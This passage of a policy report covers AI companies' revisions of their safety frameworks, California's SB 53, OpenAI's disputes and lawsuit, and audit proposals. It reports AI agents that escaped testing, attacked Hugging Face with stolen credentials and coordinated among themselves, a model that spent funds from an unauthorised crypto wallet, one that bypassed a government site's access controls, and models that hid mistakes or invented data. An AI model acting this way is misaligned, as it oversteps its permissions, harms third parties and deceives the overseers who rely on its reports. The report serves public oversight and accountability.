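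Google DeepMind's 2025 revision of its safety framework, for example, made one threshold less specific, although the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". The old version referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version referred only to acceleration "from historical rates", without the number or the baseline years.

Meta has done both better and worse than this. Its 2026 changelog stated that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But in March 2025 it had replaced its framework with a file that had different text and the same version number, so readers could not tell from the number which models Meta had promised to assess. The old text covered models that matched or exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the new text no longer covered models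 that only matched them.

### How far to trust the figures

One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Claude models also coded all the material three more times and recoded the disputed rows without seeing the earlier answers. Zhu, who had written the coding rules and held the hypothesis, settled the remaining disagreements. No other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic is also one of the companies under study, although its own results were not flattering.

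Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and whether these strengthened or weakened a commitment, but less about whether a company had announced them. Zhu measured agreement on announcements with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two models scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change had been announced or only partly announced.

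The lenient rate is also less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, because many changes moved from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It is fairly safe to conclude that companies' accounts do not clearly identify most material changes. How many changes they omit entirely depends heavily on how specific a remark must be to count as a mention.

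The study has no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether 64% is unusual. Banks' risk policies or airlines' safety manuals might do no better. The study also covers only seven companies, so one long revision can change the totals substantially.

The figures also do not show that anyone meant to hide anything. Zhu discusses an innocent mechanism called structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody in a specialised organisation sees everything, so the people who write a changelog record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. Zhu thinks this explains why changes went unmentioned in general, but that Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling better explains why weakenings went unmentioned more often. Since that pattern disappears on the lenient reading, the evidence for decoupling is modest. Zhu's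 rates, like the SaferAI scores, also cover only what companies wrote, not what they did.

### Did the law make any difference?

SB 53's duty to justify material changes does not appear to have made companies more open about revisions, since the rate of silence did not fall after January 2026. By the strict measure, it was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%.

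These figures cannot show that the law made things worse, or that it had no effect, because the two groups contain different companies. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only in the later one. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

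European rules were also coming into force at the same time, competition was intensifying, and companies could prepare for SB 53 before it applied. Anthropic's largest revision was to its voluntary policy, which the company does not treat as its SB 53 framework, so the duty to justify changes may never have applied to that revision. The later group's rate stays at 67% without it, but Zhu's sample still mixes documents with different legal status.

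The law's influence is easier to see in individual changes than in the averages. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which matches the yearly review that SB 53 and the EU Code both require. The commitment is minor, but Microsoft's changelog cited regulation as the reason for falling back to the legal minimum, describing the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

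xAI's record is harder to read. Two days before SB 53 took effect, it published a new version that strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one. Six months later it weakened 24, strengthened ten and added ten. The June 2026 version also dropped a numerical limit, under which xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In its place is a general statement that xAI applies criteria for acceptable risk. This is what someone who expects legal force to drive out numbers would predict. But xAI had also weakened 17 commitments in August 2025, before California passed the law, and the lost limit was a lenient one anyway. OpenAI likewise made outside access to its models discretionary in April 2025, so SB 53 did not cause that change.

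### A duty to list every change

Zhu argues that the laws require the wrong information from companies. SB 53 requires a justification explaining why a framework changed. The EU Code requires a changelog describing how and why it changed, but a company can arguably satisfy that by describing whole groups of commitments. Neither rule clearly requires a list of the individual commitments that changed.

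In March 2026 Anthropic revised the tiers for all four categories of risk in its compliance framework, explaining in the changelog that it did so "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". That may well be true, but readers can't tell from it whether the thresholds became stricter or looser. Outsiders couldn't compare the texts to find out, because when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosted them.

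Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a developer to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers could check against the text. The entry for M's developer might read: "We no longer promise to allow ten attempts at each question (weakened)." A redline, or marked-up copy, would also satisfy the duty. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not for version 3.0. Zhu examined one of these redlines and found that it marked all five material changes, two of which Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly identify.

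This duty would take the company little work, because it already has both versions of the document. It would also be easy to enforce by the standards of AI regulation, since anyone with the two texts could find a missing entry without seeing a test result or visiting the company. The European AI Office could start now, because signatories of the Code must send it each update within five business days.

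Companies could still comply in form only. Zhu warns that a redline can mark hundreds of edits without showing which ones matter, and the redline in the study did not show the direction of two of the five changes. A company could bury an important entry among trivial ones, call a weakening a "clarification", or decide that a change was not material. It could also write its promises so loosely that it could later change its practices without changing the wording.

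Legislators could prevent some of this by defining "material" along the lines of Zhu's six tests, and by requiring companies to show the old and new wording side by side and keep earlier versions public. These measures would not stop vague drafting, because the duty only reveals changes to promises a company has already made.

They would also have to decide which documents the duty covers. If it applied only to compliance frameworks, Anthropic could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without listing anything. If it applied to every safety policy a company publishes, a few companies might publish less. That risk seems worth taking, because an honest list takes little effort to write, and a company that would rather withdraw a promise than admit to changing it was not protecting the public much.

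## Can enforcement make companies keep and report on their promises?

SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but someone must first notice and prove the breach. OpenAI's record in 2026 is the fullest test of the law so far. A watchdog twice accused the company of violating SB 53, its agents attacked another company, and in November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

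### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that logs companies' unannounced edits to their frameworks, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

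OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combined that level of hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card published with the model. Its tests had not found long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts agreed.

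Anyone can read the framework and judge whether its wording is ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Outsiders have more trouble judging the model's autonomy, because OpenAI ran the tests and admits that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

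The timing counts against OpenAI because it explained what its promise meant in the same release that depended on the explanation. If the explanation was a material change to the framework, SB 53 gave OpenAI 30 days to publish a new version with a justification. If it only clarified what the framework already meant, OpenAI had no such duty. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and a judge might not treat it like one.

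Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it. Even so, a watchdog could not determine from public documents whether OpenAI had met these requirements. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

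### Who learned of the Hugging Face attack, and when?

In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California Attorney General Bonta gives this account in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

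The public learned of the attack from OpenAI, whose account was in the news by 22 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no disclosure rule had required OpenAI to reveal the attack. In August, OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference, including that the agents had coordinated through message boards.

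OpenAI deserves some credit for this openness, though Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have gone public itself. The episode also shows that lowering the reporting threshold would not be enough, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A short deadline is likewise of little use unless the company watches its models closely.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

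On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

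The proposal addresses unnoticed incidents. Its definition would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it includes only harm to third parties. Bonta alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI would not have to monitor for that under its own definition, although the cybersecurity requirements might help prevent it.

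When OpenAI changed its mind, it said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that the company may have wanted to look responsible to regulators and investors after the attack, or to burden its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could become a regulatory "moat", because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring technology. He added that the protections might still be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI had itself opposed state rules by arguing that large firms could absorb the costs and young ones often could not.

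One weakness of the moat theory is that SB 53 puts its demanding duties on companies with revenues above $500 million, so a start-up would escape any new duties unless legislators extended them. A simpler commercial explanation is that OpenAI was already paying for better safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and would be at less of a disadvantage if Anthropic and Google had to pay for them too. Even if that was the motive, it is no objection to the proposal. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its rivals would not have paused, and a law that imposes the same requirements on every large developer removes that excuse.

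That August, OpenAI also acted on a voluntary promise to halt development of a model that reached the Critical threshold. It judged that its forthcoming model Astra had reached that threshold for hacking, and said it had paused some internal work on the model until it could strengthen security. The promise seems to have had some effect, though pausing some work is less than halting development.

### The missing risk tiers

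In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the Midas Project made new allegations against the company, alleging at least three violations of SB 53. In the compliance framework it published in May, OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a tier for each of the framework's four kinds of risk, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

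OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It pointed out that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the compliance framework explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". It had published assessments of the models under the Preparedness Framework, including the finding that Astra was Critical for hacking.

This answer is reasonable for hacking, because the thresholds in the two documents match closely enough that a reader who knows Astra is Critical can guess its tier. The answer is much weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk, and its closest threshold is for models that improve themselves. OpenAI therefore left out a rating for the danger its agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face.

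OpenAI may never have assigned the tiers, in which case it seems to have broken its own framework. Or it may have assigned them and kept them private. That would be easier to defend, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise the results of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, and OpenAI would have to explain why the tiers were not part of those results. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but an official could find out by asking OpenAI for the tiers and the dates it assigned them.

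This makes the September allegation a better test of SB 53 than the February one. A reader can see that a system card contains no tier without measuring a model's autonomy or interpreting a disputed phrase.

### OpenAI starts publishing its incidents

On 16 September, two days after Forlini's article appeared, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary system for disclosing misbehaviour by the company's models. The system covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. OpenAI published six reports the same day. The cases included models that tried to hide mistakes or made up data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

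Altman said in early October that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). By 16 October the total was 19. The earliest incident dated from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June, months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

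The reports contain specific details that are unflattering to OpenAI. In one case from June, a model working on a test task found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money in it. The model had questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September. In another June case, which OpenAI marked as critical, a model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI disclosed that an automated grader, a second model that scored the work, had not consistently flagged the behaviour.

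But OpenAI chose what to include. It did not name the government whose website its model had entered, and did not immediately answer when Forlini asked. People affected by an incident may also need to know long before a public report appears. The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

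### California sues

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident about two months before suing OpenAI. At the end of September, it served a subpoena on the company and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco.

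The caption of the complaint cites two bodies of law, and neither is SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices of every kind. The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the public's safety or use of property. A forum user's longer summary of the claims, Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, does not list SB 53 among them either. Bonta alleges that OpenAI:

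- deceived people with misleading statements about the safety of its models
- gained access to other organisations' systems by deception, because its agents impersonated people and used stolen or falsified credentials
- acted unfairly by developing very capable models without safeguards to match
- created a public nuisance through the break-ins and the continuing risk to anyone with a device connected to the internet

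The claim about misleading statements relies on what OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure research environments, under strict control and with constant oversight. Bonta alleges that, contrary to these assurances, OpenAI deliberately removed protections during testing, missed warning signs for weeks, learned of the attack from its victim and failed to follow its own internal policies. If he can prove this, the assurances become evidence of deception, even if no AI law required OpenAI to give them.

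OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri has a point about other labs, since Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed escapes. But his reply does not address whether OpenAI's assurances were true. A court has yet to decide that, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

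Bonta also disputes that OpenAI engaged constructively. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Vinyas thought that if this is true, it is hard to believe OpenAI made its statements about the importance of transparency in good faith. The alleged conduct also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's request for a stricter law three months earlier.

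### Why not use SB 53?

The Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report, so Bonta had little basis to sue OpenAI for failing to file one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its own framework, and it has the good-faith exemption. The Unfair Competition Law is not limited to those subjects and offers remedies beyond a fine. Bonta wants OpenAI to fix the practices behind the nuisance, repay money it gained unfairly and give up profits.

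The Unfair Competition Law's penalties look small beside SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Vinyas reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Suppose it counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two defendants:

*80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000*

If it instead counted every customer a misleading statement reached, the total for a million customers would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. The figures are hypothetical, but they show why a company might fear a general consumer law more than one written for AI.

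The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, under the state's consumer protection law and public nuisance law, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October, with particular concern for young users. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, but advocacy groups can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Four of them did so in November in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants.

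The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is also using powers that predate frontier AI. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Testimony lets the agency ask about matters that no published document mentions. Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

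### Nineteen incidents or more than 80?

Bonta states in his complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may not measure the same thing, so the gap doesn't prove that the company hid the other incidents.

| | Published cases | Admission to the Attorney General |
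|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 by 16 October | More than 80 by 16 November |
| What counts | Misalignment, including hidden mistakes and invented data | Loss of control of autonomous agents |
| Period | January to 6 October 2026 | Not given in the complaint's introduction |
| Who chose the cases | OpenAI | OpenAI supplied the number to the state |

A model that invents data has misbehaved, but people wouldn't ordinarily say its developer had lost control of it. Some of the 19 may therefore not be among the 80, which would make the gap larger than it looks. But a single report can describe several related events, and the 80 may include brief escapes that did no harm or incidents from earlier years. OpenAI had also said in October that it would publish more. Bonta told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the 80 sound alike, but the number doesn't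 show how many resembled that attack.

The comparison shows that the public could not have worked out the scale of the problem from OpenAI's reports, since 19 detailed cases don't show how many others the company left out. It does not prove that OpenAI concealed serious incidents. OpenAI could fix this without publishing 80 reports by giving the total for each quarter, defining what it counts, and sorting the incidents by severity.

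The public knows the larger number because the state asked for information and then put the answer in a lawsuit. This is the clearest result of enforcement so far, but it is limited, because Bonta says his office still lacks the details.

### Does enforcement teach companies to publish less?

If lawyers for the developer of the hypothetical model M read Bonta's complaint, they would probably advise the company to delete any claim that it tests its models under constant oversight, unless it can prove this. The public would lose nothing, because readers learn almost nothing about a model from a vague reassurance, and a false one is worse than none.

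Incident reports are more worrying. An accurate report that M escaped in June and that its developer noticed in September would not mislead anyone, but it could help a plaintiff show that the developer was careless. Bonta uses the incidents that OpenAI and others identified after the Hugging Face attack to argue that the attack was not an isolated one. A company that never looked for such incidents would have had less to disclose. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to write fewer reports, or even to monitor its models less closely, which would be worse.

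OpenAI's conduct does not yet fit this prediction. The number of cases it had published rose from six to 19 in the month after 16 September. A state investigation was open at the time, and a subpoena arrived halfway through the month. The investigation may have encouraged OpenAI to publish, since a company that expects the state to find something has reason to disclose it first. However, all 19 reports came before the lawsuit. If OpenAI publishes fewer or vaguer reports from now on, and its rivals decline to start similar pages, the most likely explanation will be the lawyers' caution.

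Companies also take a legal risk when they hide an incident. Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help, and Bonta presents OpenAI's alleged refusal to cooperate as part of the case against it. Companies will have less reason to hide incidents if victims, journalists and investigators keep uncovering them. Legislators could further encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and increasing them for those it hides.

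Enforcement has shown much less about whether companies keep the promises in their frameworks. Bonta's suit isn't legally based on either of the Midas Project's allegations, so it may end without anyone deciding whether "ambiguous" wording excuses a company or whether a company can leave out its own risk tiers. Lawsuits are also slow. A commenter under Vinyas's post doubted that this one would have any effect in time unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. Bonta could settle the question of the tiers sooner by asking OpenAI for them and publishing the answer.

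## Would outside auditors and government testers find out more?

An auditor who could open OpenAI's records would probably learn within a day whether the company ever assigned the missing risk tiers. She still wouldn't know whether the models were safe, and an audit law may never ask her. The word "audit" covers three different checks:

- **Procedure:** did the company do what its own framework promises?
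- **Claims:** are the company's statements about its models true?
- **Safety:** are the models safe enough to use, whatever the framework promises?

The invented model M could pass one check and fail another, because its developer's framework doesn't specify how many attempts to allow. An auditor who checks procedure finds that the evaluation team ran the test, the executives approved the release and the system card reports the 54%, so M passes. An auditor who checks claims reruns the test or reads the memo, and learns that M scored 63% with ten attempts. She would report that M is below the 60% threshold only if a user gets a single try. An auditor who judges safety has to ask whether that threshold was sensible, and whether M's value to legitimate biologists justifies the help it might give a malicious novice.

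Companies are most comfortable with outsiders who check the companies' own claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or its claims about capabilities and safeguards, "where appropriate". METR's invited reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were checks of this kind, which leave the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

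American lawmakers and officials have now passed, proposed or arranged versions of all three checks.

| Scheme | What the outsider checks | Who chooses the outsider | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Procedure | The company | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Procedure | The company | Federal bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | Safety | The company, from a licensed list | Federal bill, not law |
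| California, AB 1 | Claims and safety | The state | Introduced on 7 December |
| Federal testing arrangement | The model itself, before wide release | The federal government | Voluntary, under an executive order of June 2026 |

### Illinois checks procedure

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Each company hires its own auditor, who checks whether the company followed its framework.

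An outside audit would answer some of the questions that the Midas Project could not. An auditor who knew little about AI could still report whether OpenAI had assigned its tiers. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would be harder for her, because she would first have to decide what the "ambiguous" promise meant, and her client, OpenAI, would strongly favor one interpretation.

A procedure audit checks whether a company did what it promised, so the audit is weaker when the promises are vague. If M's developer has replaced "ten attempts, counting the best answer" with "methods we consider appropriate", the auditor can confirm only that the developer considered its methods appropriate. A yearly audit also gives the developer's lawyers another reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

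Still, procedure audits have advantages. They are fairly cheap, two competent auditors should usually agree, and a team tempted to skip a slow test will know someone will ask for the results.

### The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of audit

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would require an audit of procedures at more companies and a safety judgement on the largest.

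The procedure audit would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each would hire an auditor every year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to all the records, systems and staff reasonably needed for the audit, and to the unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

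A bad report could be expensive. The bill makes it a legal duty to follow the framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and counts every day as a separate violation. For a breach that lasted 30 days:

*30 × $1 million = $30 million*

SB 53 has the same maximum per violation but doesn't multiply it by the day.

The safety judgement would apply only to developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its work would cover models that the company uses only in-house. It would report at least every six months, and a bad finding would set off a sequence of deadlines:

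1. The organisation sends its report to the company and the department at the same time, so the company can't soften it first.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the organisation what it will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

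If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The consequences of a less serious finding are less clear. The bill's penalties cover a company that fails to hire an assessor, denies it access or misrepresents the assessor's findings, but not one that declines to follow a recommendation. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and much of the scheme's force would depend on them.

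The standard the assessors would apply is also very demanding. The bill calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion, and that the catastrophe it might contribute to would cost $10 trillion. The two balance when the probability of the catastrophe is:

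*$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.005, or 1 in 200*

The model passes comfortably if the probability is 1 in 1,000 and fails badly if it is 1 in 100. These figures are invented, but any real case would have the same structure. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, so two honest assessors could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the model passes.

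The bill will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so its supporters would probably have to reintroduce it. Once it became law, the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Companies would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an assessor, so the first assessment might come more than 18 months after the law passed.

### AB 1 would put evaluators inside the company

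California may move sooner. In November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and for a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

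AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, followed on 7 December. Her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), presents it as a stronger SB 53. The bill would require large developers, defined as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, to accept "embedded evaluators", outside experts whom the state assigns to work inside the company. All frontier developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) adds that the bill lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as Europe's, and counts an AI system's ability to improve itself as a catastrophic risk.

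An evaluator who is at the company every week has a large advantage over one who visits once a year. A visiting auditor reads the records the company kept, and she may never hear about the ten-attempt run if the team called it exploratory. An embedded evaluator might be in the room when the biologist objects. She could also follow the constantly changing internal models that Kwon and Casper worry about.

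It is harder to say whether the evaluator would have caught the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim, so there was no internal finding for her to read. But she might have noticed that nobody was watching the agents closely, and said so months earlier.

Bad findings could have immediate consequences. Under a California bill, the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to disclose information about an incident, to contain it, or to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The bill also widens the definition of such an incident to cover the escapes of summer 2026.

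Attorney General Bonta co-sponsors AB 1, and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it and expects the legislature to fix its technical problems. He reports that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed it. But the bill has only just begun moving through the legislature, and Congress could override it. Newsweek describes a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would block state rules on AI development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

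A companion bill, SB 27, proposes a narrower check on companies' claims. Developers would publish each month how they divide their computing among reducing risk, research and serving customers, and an independent body would verify the figures. Auditors can measure computing much more easily than they can judge danger, and the figures would show whether a company that talks about safety uses any of its computing for it.

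### How sure can an auditor be?

Auditors who answer the same question can differ in how much they have to trust the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make that difference explicit.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, she sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and examines the organisation as a whole. At level 3 she makes fewer assumptions still, and at level 4 she can rule out that the company has deceived her about anything significant. Nobody can yet carry out a level 3 or level 4 audit.

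Audits can't fully replace trust if an auditor can't rule out serious deception. They narrow what a company could be dishonest about, but the public still depends partly on the company's honesty.

Brundage and colleagues nevertheless have in mind far wider access than most outside testers get. It includes the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing, documents about who approved what, and interviews with staff. The auditor would also choose her own measures and criteria. This matters for M because an auditor who has to use the company's test as written will reproduce the 54%, while one who can design her own test will probably allow several attempts.

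They also want each audit report to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, because a model, the software around it and the way people use it can all change within days. The House of Representatives bill includes a version of this idea, giving an assessor seven days to report after learning that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

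### Government testing behind closed doors

Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily let the federal government examine their frontier models before wide release. Officials can then raise problems while a company still has time to fix them. This provides some accountability, since companies answer to someone with power over them, but the terms of the arrangement are confidential, so the public learns almost nothing from it.

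In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter asking the White House to release the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories argued that secrecy would erode public trust in the government's oversight. They also objected that the government had shared the terms only with the largest companies, which could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and help the largest companies capture their regulator.

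They have a good case. The government has sound reasons to hide the contents of a test, such as the questions it uses to probe a model's knowledge of nerve agents, but much weaker reasons to hide the rules, such as how long the review lasts, which companies take part, or what happens when the testers and the company disagree.

Critics also claim that the arrangement amounts to licensing. The letter from ARI gives this some support, since it says the review includes "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". If officials can keep a model off the market, the company needs their permission in practice, whatever the executive order calls it. A company doesn't need permission under a scheme it is free to refuse, but how free it is depends on what would happen if it refused. A company that expected to lose government contracts, for example, might feel it had no choice. Outsiders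 can't settle the argument without seeing the terms, which is perhaps the strongest reason to publish them.

Neither proposed law would require a licence for every model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the assessors, and a company could release a model without asking permission unless the Secretary intervened. AB 1 would require an assessment before release and give the state emergency powers.

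### What happened when Gujarat's factories stopped choosing their auditors

Under SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, a company would choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient, even if the law forbids any payment tied to the result. An experiment in India measured how much this matters.

In the state of Gujarat, the more polluting industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a randomly chosen 233 of them under new rules, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules changed several things at once:

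- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent inspectors went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the inspectors' readings

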